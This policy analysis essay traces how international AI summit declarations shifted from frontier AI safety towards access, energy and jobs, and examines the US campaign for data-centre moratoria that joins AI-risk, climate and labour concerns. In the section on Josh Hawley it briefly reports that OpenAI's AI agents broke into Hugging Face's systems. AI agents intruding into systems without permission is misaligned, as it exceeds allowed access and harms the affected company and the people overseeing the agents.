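The international AI summits began with a single cause, the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, whereas supporters of the Green New Deal combined several from the start. The first summit was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Governments added the environment, jobs and global inequality over the next three, in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each summit produced at least one declaration with a list of signatories, so readers can check whether more governments took part as the agenda grew and what happened to the original subject.

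The added subjects were narrower than climate change or inequality as a whole. The declarations' environmental passages mostly concern AI's energy use, and their passages on inequality mostly concern poor countries' lack of access to AI. No government used the declarations to promise income transfers or cuts in its total emissions.

### What the four declarations covered

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments recognised that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also called bias and privacy critically important, named clean energy and climate among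 AI's possible uses, and supported helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. But their agenda for frontier risk had only two items: a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and national policies based on it.

At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. They wanted to bridge digital divides between and within countries, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. But the summit also produced the most specific safety promises of the series. Sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI promised safety frameworks to keep the risks from their systems tolerable. Governments agreed to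 define risk thresholds, or levels of danger that would call for particular responses, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes for the Paris summit: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. In the final statement, governments gave priority to narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, shaping labour markets and making AI "sustainable for people and the planet". They gave safety one paragraph of about 70 words, in which they praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised more work on transparency and the reliability of information. They set no risk thresholds and did not mention catastrophe.

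The environmental theme led to some practical work. France and two UN agencies started a coalition for sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The International Energy Agency announced an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity use. This data could help governments plan, but it wouldn't cut emissions by itself.

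The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to AI. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. The closest passage is about the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Companies separately made voluntary promises to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, to help researchers study the effects on jobs, and to improve testing in languages that AI handles poorly.

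Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also points out that the declaration calls for fair access to AI but avoids the fact that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and expertise. Governments had therefore moved the agenda towards global inequality without addressing inequality of power, the kind most closely connected to AI risk.

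### The case for a wider agenda

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, argued that a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system from international governance. It shared the worry that speculative dangers would distract governments from present harms.

Others worried about which countries the narrow agenda served. After Bletchley, Xiaolan Fu, who studies technology and development at Oxford, said in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) that she hoped Britain's new safety institute would consider low-income countries and make sure AI worked well at every level of development. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the French hosts similarly called for AI that serves everyone under inclusive governance.

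A wide agenda can still include strict rules. Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit for France, had called for a €500 million fund for public interest AI, help for developing countries to pay for computing, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards and audit systems. The Paris statement left out the last proposal, which would have gone further on safety than anything agreed at Bletchley.

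### Who signed

These counts come from the lists of countries in the official texts:

| Text | Countries | African countries | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | 58 | 7 | No | No | Yes |
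| New Delhi declaration | 87 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The European Union joined all five. The Paris figure comes from the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. An earlier version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists Estonia twice and includes companies and nonprofits. Later reports put the Paris total at 61 countries. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries for New Delhi.

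According to the official lists, participation grew from about 15% of the UN's 193 member states at Bletchley to 45% in New Delhi. But the number of signatures also depends on whom the host invites. The summits had two tracks, a large one that included China and a smaller one for American allies. The ten countries behind the Seoul leaders' declaration were the same ten that had backed *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement on AI testing, at Bletchley. The Seoul declaration had few signatories because it belonged to the smaller track, so their number is weak evidence of how popular the agenda was.

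Location probably mattered too. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka were not on the Paris list but all endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, perhaps because India was the host. A narrow text could still gain supporters after its summit, as the Bletchley Declaration did when New Zealand joined almost a year later.

The breadth of a summit's agenda doesn't explain whether China signed the resulting text. China signed at Bletchley, where the agenda was narrowest, and in Paris and New Delhi, where it was much broader, but it signed neither of the texts from Seoul.

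The wider agenda may well have attracted countries with no advanced AI industry by offering them access and training. For AI risk, though, the most important signatures come from countries whose companies build the most powerful systems. Nolan reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and both had already signed at Bletchley. An extra 59 signatures would make more difference to a plan for sharing computing power than to a limit on training dangerous models.

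Signing was also cheap, since a government could endorse all of these declarations without changing a law.

### Who refused in Paris

Six of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration are not listed as signatories of the Paris statement: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. The absence of the first two drew the most attention.

The United States did not immediately give a reason for not signing the summit's statement, according to Reuters. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) recounts that Vice President JD Vance had told the summit he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance, and the government also wanted more on national security.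 The prime minister's spokesperson said Britain would sign only initiatives in its national interest.

If these explanations are sincere, the two governments wanted different changes. Britain asked for more substance on governance and security, while Vance's speech suggests that the United States wanted less regulation. Neither publicly objected to the sections on jobs or the environment as such, so their refusal is weak evidence that adding those subjects caused it.

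Some people worried about AI risk were unhappy with what the summits left out. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called Paris a missed opportunity and asked for more attention to security risks and the speed of progress. After New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, said that delegates had discussed loss of control and child safety in the corridors with greater urgency than ever, but that the official outcome omitted both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, saying it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all and that he hoped binding agreements would follow.

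### Why safety received less attention

Risk thresholds are the clearest case of a safety commitment that disappeared from the agenda. Governments agreed in Seoul to define them, but neither later declaration contains any. The Paris signatories did at least acknowledge the companies' frameworks. The new subjects may have displaced safety commitments, since a summit has limited time and its declaration has to be short, but they were not the only change.

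The agenda widened before the US and British governments changed. Leaders added innovation and inclusivity in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and the British Conservatives who had hosted Bletchley were still in office. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo drafted before the Paris meeting, warned that the series might lose focus and political attention.

The United States refused to sign the Paris statement three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. A year later, his administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which also covers energy, skills and access for poor countries. The Paris statement's breadth alone therefore can't explain why the United States rejected it.

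The wording about governance may explain the difference. In Paris, signatories supported stronger international coordination and a UN dialogue on governing AI. In New Delhi, they stressed national sovereignty and described most of their initiatives as voluntary. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight in his speech there and encouraged countries to build on American technology. The New Delhi text contained little that conflicted with that position.

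Commercial competition also gave hosts a reason to talk less about AI's dangers. Some policymakers told Nolan that Paris had begun a shift from governance to commerce, and that New Delhi felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Outside the summits, the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken parts of its AI law, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies*.

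This partly fits the argument that bigger interests capture broad movements. But Anton Leicht had expected labour and environmental groups to push safety aside, and industry gained most instead. A summit devoted only to safety and investment might have lost its safety content in the same way. Separating the effect of a wider agenda from that of promoting industry would require a summit that added climate and inequality without promoting industry, and none of the four did.

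### Safety work outside the declarations

Researchers continued some of the work begun at Bletchley. More than 90 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review commissioned through the summits. At Seoul, the ten countries on the smaller track and the EU also backed cooperation between their safety researchers in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024).

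The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series of meetings between leading scientists, seeks agreement on extreme risks and promotes international standards, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In New Delhi, AI Safety Connect organised a meeting that included the head of the OECD, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, and a World Bank vice president, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

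Research and discussion can continue even if a summit declaration omits them. Limits on dangerous AI systems are harder to move to another forum, because only governments can enforce any threshold that scientists recommend.

### Two appeals that group global threats

In 2024 The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. Unlike the previous year's statement on extinction from AI, the letter includes climate change, but it doesn't list economic inequality as a threat. The Elders say in *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* that more than 150 leaders, experts and public figures from nearly 60 countries signed. The letter's web page shows 2,672 signatures in all.

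The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* urges leaders to think beyond the next election, cooperate and respect international law, but makes a separate practical request on each issue. It asks governments to agree on financing for clean energy, restart nuclear arms talks, conclude a fair pandemic treaty and begin building global governance for AI.

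Some of what the letter called for later happened. In September 2024 the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact, which included plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and in May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. But the UN had proposed the compact in 2021, and talks on the pandemic agreement began the same year, long before the letter. There is no public evidence that the letter changed either text, let alone that combining four threats made it effective.

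The Doomsday Clock goes further and reduces several threats to one number. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit founded by scientists from the American atomic bomb project, has used the Clock since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 its experts moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest ever. They set it by judgement and publish no formula for weighing a warmer climate against a new arms race. The Clock might not move if one danger fell while another rose.

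In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the experts also treat the rise of autocracy as a risk factor for the other threats. They make four groups of requests:

- The United States and Russia should discuss limits on their nuclear arsenals, and all nuclear powers should refrain from explosive tests and destabilising missile defences.
- Countries should prevent the creation of "mirror life", synthetic organisms that could evade natural defences, and reduce the chance that AI helps people make biological weapons.
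- The US Congress should support renewable energy and a rapid reduction in fossil fuel use.
- The United States, Russia and China should discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in the control of nuclear weapons.

Two of these requests link AI to another threat because the dangers overlap directly. The climate request would be the same if AI didn't exist, and none of the four deals with AI systems escaping human control. The Bulletin has bundled the threats in its message but left different governments to act on each one.

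The Clock still stood at 85 seconds to midnight that September, when the Bulletin received the Miwon Peace Prize in Seoul. The Elders had been the first winners, according to The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026). Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general and a member of The Elders, praised the Clock at the event but said too few governments had the courage to stand up for cooperation. The appeals by the Bulletin and The Elders have earned recognition, but there is no good evidence that grouping the threats has led a government to adopt a policy it would otherwise have rejected.

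## Data centres as a common target for AI, climate and labour campaigns

The American campaign against data centres is the most direct test so far of combining AI risk, climate change and inequality, because people with any of these concerns can oppose the same data centre. People who fear losing control of AI want fewer places to train it, climate campaigners want fewer gas plants, and low-income households want smaller electricity bills. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, combines all these aims.

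### What the bill requires

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including work already under way, until Congress passed legislation that met a list of conditions. The ban would cover any site where companies develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site that has power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling and can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes. Connected sites with the same owner would count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by dividing a large campus into small buildings.

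| Subject | What the new laws must ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | The federal government reviews and approves them before release, so that they don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
| Jobs | Policies prevent AI from displacing workers |
| Wealth | AI companies share the wealth they generate with the American people |
| Household bills | New data centres don't raise them |
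| Climate | New data centres don't worsen climate change or harm the environment |
| Local consent | Affected communities can approve or reject each site |
| Subsidies | No government subsidises the sites |
| Labour standards | The sites create union jobs with prevailing wages and apprenticeships |

The laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over.

The bill opens with ten warning signs about AI, mostly quotations from executives. Six concern lost jobs, one is Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction, and another is about a Louisiana data centre that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. None mentions climate change, which appears only among the conditions for ending the pause. The sponsors therefore justify the pause mainly by AI's threat to jobs and to humanity.

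The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The sponsors present this as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). But "comparable" refers to the bill's whole list of conditions, so a country with strict AI safety tests but no rule on sharing AI companies' wealth might not qualify.

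### The effect of requiring every condition

The moratorium would stay in place until the laws met every condition. If Congress created a federal review of AI models but did nothing about electricity bills, building would still be illegal. AI companies that wanted to build would therefore have a reason to support climate and labour rules they might otherwise oppose. They would also find it harder to split the coalition, since conceding to environmental groups alone would not let them build.

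The list is hard to satisfy because it is long. If Congress had a 90% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, and the chances were independent, it would have a 43% chance of meeting them all. At 80% each, it would have a 17% chance. In practice, one bargain could settle several conditions together, which would improve the odds. But some conditions are worded very strictly, and it is hard to imagine a policy that would prevent AI from displacing any workers at all.

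A later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because no Congress can bind the next. The Act's main effect would be to change who gains from deadlock, since companies can currently build when Congress does nothing, but under the Act they couldn't. The Act would normally need 60 votes to pass the Senate, but afterwards 41 senators could block most attempts to repeal it.

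However, the three causes would not gain equally from deadlock. Suppose Congress agreed on AI safety and clean power but not on how to share AI companies' wealth. Campaigners who mainly want AI to slow down would still have their pause, but construction workers would have no data centres to build and nobody would receive a dividend. Some coalition members would therefore have a reason to hope their partners' negotiations failed.

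People worried about AI risk would also find a gap in the conditions. Federal review would apply before companies release a product, so a company could still use a dangerous model internally, as Leicht feared. Companies could also keep training new models in existing data centres throughout the pause.

### The letter from 500 organisations

On 11 June 2026 more than 500 organisations sent Congress a letter asking for a national moratorium on approving and building data centres. Food & Water Watch organised the letter, according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*. The signatories included Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, Americans for Financial Reform and Third Act, which Bill McKibben founded. They also launched a Stop Data Centers Coalition to support state and local campaigns.

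In the passages Common Dreams quotes, the groups write most about fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies and rising electricity prices. They also say AI is causing "lost jobs, social instability, and economic concentration". They don't mention extinction, misuse or loss of control, and none of the 12 signatories the article names works mainly on AI risk.

The letter, which doesn't endorse a particular bill, sets a different test for ending the moratorium. The groups want regulations that protect communities, families, the environment and health from damage the industry is already doing. Congress could arguably do that with rules on power, water and pollution, without reviewing any AI models. The coalition's members agree that construction should stop but have not committed to the same conditions for restarting it.

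The sponsors' language also varied. In March they jointly said that AI products must not threaten "the future of humanity". The equivalent sentence in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published that June by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, ends with "long-term economic and social stability". One phrase in a press release is weak evidence that the message about AI risk was diluted, and some politicians later gave that risk more emphasis. After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Democrats should begin with a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*.

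### Congress after the midterm elections

Ocasio-Cortez's bill started with nine cosponsors. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary for investors, reports that it had 20 by November, all Democrats. Neither chamber had passed it by early December. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that several members and newly elected representatives renewed the call for a moratorium on 17 November. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

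President Trump supports building more data centres and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Heffernan cites projections that Democrats will hold just over 250 House seats and 54 Senate seats, with two Senate races undecided. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, an override would need votes from dozens of Republicans in the House and at least 11 in the Senate.

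Democrats are also divided. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a resolution that The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* presents as an alternative to Ocasio-Cortez's bill. In October Common Dreams complained that Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had yet to organise a common position. Most House Democrats had supported the Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican-led bill that would have required states to consider standards for dividing data centres' electricity costs.

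A Senate Democrat blocked that bill in September because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Democrats preferred stronger proposals, including one that would make the largest data centres pay the costs they impose on the grid. Trump had said he would sign the weaker bill. Households may do better if a stronger bill passes in 2027, but so far neither has become law.

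Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most prominent Republican to call for a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that he made the call in November after heavy Republican losses. He had already cosponsored a bill requiring data centres to have their own power supply, and had opened an investigation into OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He therefore cares about both household bills and AI systems acting without permission, but he may not accept the climate, union and wealth-sharing conditions in the Sanders bill.

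### Pauses in states, counties and cities

States and towns have done much more than Congress. In March 2026 Sanders's office counted over 100 communities with moratoria and 12 states considering them. By August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In November voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures involving data centres and backed some form of restriction in all but one, Edwards reports.

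New York became the first state with a moratorium in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused new hyperscale data centres (the largest kind) by executive order. Some legislators thought the order too weak, and in December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to her desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which had much the same effect as a moratorium, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.

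Even places that depend on the industry have stopped accepting projects. Loudoun County in Virginia has 245 data centres operating or under construction, and expects them to provide $1.3 billion, or 40% of its revenue, in its 2027 budget. Its board voted 7 to 1, with one abstention, to refuse new applications for 12 months, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*. Existing sites can keep operating and paying taxes, so the county is giving up only growth.

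Most of these measures are temporary, partly for legal reasons. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) warns that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court because it would exclude a lawful use of land. Developers can challenge temporary pauses too, for example by arguing that a council lacked the authority to adopt one or used a resolution where state law required an ordinance.

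New Mexico's proposed data centre moratorium shows how a demand can be weakened as it gains support. When Representative Micaela Lara Cadena and three colleagues proposed it in July, other legislators told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to pause large projects on her first day. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that some politicians who had helped bring a huge data centre to the state now supported a moratorium too. Lara Cadena accused them of "co-opting" the campaign to dilute the rules that would follow. One of them, Nathan Small, said he was responding to constituents' concerns about electricity prices and water. Both accounts could be true, since legislators can sincerely want a pause and still prefer weaker rules afterwards.

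### What the polls measure

Polls consistently find that most Americans, including most Republicans, don't want an AI data centre near them. Grist's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* gives Gallup's figures, and Common Dreams gives those from Quinnipiac:

| Poll | Democrats opposed | Independents opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported in June 2026 | 75% | Not given | 63% | 12 points |
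| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 85% | 76% | 55% | 30 points |

The wider gap in September could mean that the issue was becoming more partisan as the election approached, or that the pollsters used different questions and samples. Repeated polls by the same organisation are better evidence of change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that overall opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in March to 61% in July, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*.

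Opposing a local site is much easier than supporting the federal bill. A person can want a data centre built in the next county, or want its operator to pay for its power lines, without supporting a nationwide halt. Pollsters also didn't ask people to accept all eight of the bill's conditions. Matt Hasan, an economist whom Newsweek interviewed, similarly distinguishes a coalition that demands accountability from one that is prepared to stop construction nationally.

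Opposition to data centres is somewhat linked to worry about AI. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local sites, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But "harm" could mean lost jobs or fake videos as well as catastrophe. When another pollster, Heatmap, let people explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, very few gave a reason related to AI safety.

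### Divided unions

Jacobin reports that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly taking opposite sides on data centres. Construction workers earn wages from building them, while office workers fear the AI that runs in them. The bill addresses both groups' concerns: it would require union jobs at future sites and protection against displacement by AI. But construction workers would lose work as soon as the moratorium began and get better conditions only after it ended.

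Suppose an electrician earns $10,000 a year more at data centres than at other available jobs, and the new labour standards would add another $2,000 a year. A two-year moratorium would cost the electrician $20,000, and it would take ten years of the extra pay from the standards to make up that loss. The 2022 climate law instead attached its wage rules to tax credits for new projects, so construction unions could gain from it immediately.

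Jacobin suggests a way for construction unions to cooperate with opponents of data centres. Because AI companies need construction workers, the unions could demand safety measures, protection for other people's jobs and a share of the profits. This would give office workers an ally with bargaining power, but it would also give the unions a reason to oppose an indefinite halt to construction, because their power comes from being able to build or refuse.

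### Whether Republicans will stay opposed

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local disputes over data centres, found that Republican officials tend to raise tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats emphasise the environment and natural resources. These differences matter little when a council only has to reject a building, but they become important for a bill like Sanders's, because Republicans who want cheaper electricity would have to support union labour and wealth-sharing too.

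Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Grist that the campaign reminded him of the early fight against fracking, which many Republicans initially joined. New York banned fracking in 2014, and Beauchamp expected other states to follow. Instead, fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials persuaded people to see opposition to fracking as an environmentalist attack on energy and jobs, and only five states now have bans.

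The 2026 election results could lead Republicans either to adopt opposition to data centres or to attack it. Most voters who opposed local data centres backed Democrats, according to CBS News, which could make the issue look like a Democratic cause. But Hawley responded to his party's losses by asking Republicans to act on data centres before they lost their majority. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had long courted the industry, paused new grid connections during the summer. He then lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to halt new projects until the state had better safeguards. Republicans who want to win back voters who oppose data centres have a reason to adopt the issue.

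The Sanders bill has no Republican cosponsors, although most Republican voters oppose local data centres. The bill's many conditions may be one reason for the lack of cosponsors. But Republican legislators also have to consider Trump's support for the industry and their party's general dislike of federal regulation, so it's unclear how a simpler moratorium would have fared.

### Whether stopping sites slows AI

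In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) doubt that local campaigns can do much to restrain AI companies. They argue that companies can withstand the loss of many proposals and defeat opponents when a site really matters. Officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued, forced a settlement and began work.

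They also think campaigns succeed most often against early, speculative proposals that might never have been built. Grist reports that opponents stalled or blocked at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, but this total may therefore overstate how much construction the campaigns prevented. Some developers will also have moved their projects elsewhere.

Andy Masley, a writer who worries about AI risk but disputes many environmental claims about AI, makes the same argument about safety. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that one state's year-long ban would delay AI progress by five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked sites elsewhere. Masley adds that companies train their most advanced models on perhaps a dozen campuses, and that no local block he knows of has stopped one of these campuses. Local bans mostly make it slower and more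 expensive for people to use existing models.

Office workers might welcome that effect. If computing is scarce, replacing staff with AI will cost companies more. So a ban that does little to prevent a dangerous training run could still protect some jobs for a while.

Supporters of a moratorium can reply that computing power is one of the few parts of AI development that governments can easily control. A campus that uses as much power as a city is much easier for officials to find than a new algorithm. Masley accepts that this helps with governing AI, but worries that local bans could drive companies to spread their computing across smaller sites that are harder to monitor.

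A national halt would also prevent developers from moving between states. Suppose half of AI progress comes from additional computing power and half from better methods, and other countries don't make up the difference. Freezing American computing power for a year would then delay progress by about six months. Multiplying Narayanan's estimate by 50 states gives a delay of only 10 to 21 days. The results differ because nobody has established how much the next year's progress depends on new data centres. Masley himself says that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy.

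After the midterms, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the results would make data centres harder to build, and fears of new restrictions contributed to a large fall in AI-related shares, UA.News reports. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, responded that local measures would mostly not affect existing projects. Higher costs for future sites could still slow AI, even if companies eventually found somewhere to build.

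But governments can control AI through data centres only if they know what happens inside. The Sanders bill would require the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and jobs, among other subjects. The required subjects don't include the site's chips or the models that companies train there, so the reports would help environmental and labour campaigners enforce their demands much more than they would help officials monitor dangerous AI.

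### Weak statistics and new supporters

Masley also argues that safety advocates should not repeat environmental claims they know to be weak. He cites a headline suggesting that a data centre's water use had dried up people's taps, when the story was about its construction, not its normal water use. He also disputes the idea that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. He says he knows of no AI safety group that spreads such claims.

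He thinks that borrowing bad arguments would damage trust in a field whose claims already sound strange. It could also spread the view that AI is wasteful and useless, which makes people less likely to consider whether it might become dangerously powerful. People who joined because of a false claim about water might leave, or resist correction, once they heard the facts.

Masley goes further and argues that people who understood the full costs and benefits would usually accept a local data centre. Evidence on household bills weakens that claim. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes a *Nature Energy* study in which Cornell researchers examined four large power grids and data on 4,000 existing and proposed data centres. They found that in 2025 the extra energy costs fell hardest on lower-income rural households. Safety advocates who want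 to support their neighbours can cite this kind of evidence without repeating the claims about water.

A practical reason to join the campaign, even if blocking a particular site does nothing for safety, is that it brings people to meetings where they may first hear about AI risk. Grist reports more than 800 groups opposing about 1,500 planned data centres across 49 states, and some people already attend because of existential fears about AI. Masley agrees that the campaign is a good opportunity to talk to the public. But nobody has shown how many of those who come because of noise or electricity bills later support limits on advanced models.

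The campaign could also reduce public demand for other AI laws. Masley worries that voters will think a politician who bans data centres is tougher on AI than one who regulates the models, and will see little need for a second bill once a moratorium has passed. Sanders's later bill on superintelligence is some evidence against this. By November it had 12 House cosponsors to the moratorium's 20, though it had been introduced there three months later.

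### What each cause has gained and lost

Climate campaigners have gained the most so far. They helped win pauses that took effect and found a popular local cause after the Green New Deal Network closed. Yoder reports that Saul Levin, the network's former campaigns director, now campaigns against data centres and started a group chat to help local opponents organise.

The reduction in emissions is probably much smaller than the political gain. A one-gigawatt data centre running constantly on gas power would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which at $195 a tonne would do nearly $700 million of damage. If a town blocks the site and there is an 80% chance that the company builds it elsewhere, the expected saving is only 0.7 million tonnes a year. According to Schneier and Sanders, heating buildings causes 10% of global carbon emissions, and heat pumps on renewable power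 could cut those emissions by a factor of five. That would save about 3.2 billion tonnes a year, as much as permanently stopping more than 900 of these sites. Climate groups therefore lose potential emissions cuts if the fight over data centres takes staff and attention from heating.

For people concerned about inequality, the clearest gain is that politicians in both parties now argue about who should pay for data centres' electricity. Campaigners have made little progress on their bigger economic demands. Congress has not required AI companies to share their wealth or protect workers from displacement. Construction workers also have a direct reason to resist the pause.

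A long moratorium could also increase inequality by giving more power to companies that already own large data centres. They could keep using them while new competitors could not build their own, and if demand for AI kept growing, they could charge more for scarce computing. Schneier and Sanders instead propose taxing AI computation and funding publicly controlled AI, which would address the companies' wealth more directly.

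People concerned about AI risk have gained a prominent place for it in a federal bill and potential allies in both parties, but little protection from it. The data-centre restrictions that have taken effect mostly address other problems. Denton cited utility costs, the environment and grid reliability for its pause, and voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres to protect air, water and public health. This may be because cities have more authority over land and water than over AI models, rather than because campaign partners traded safety away. Still, Denton can lift its pause once it has new local rules, even if the next generation of AI is no safer.
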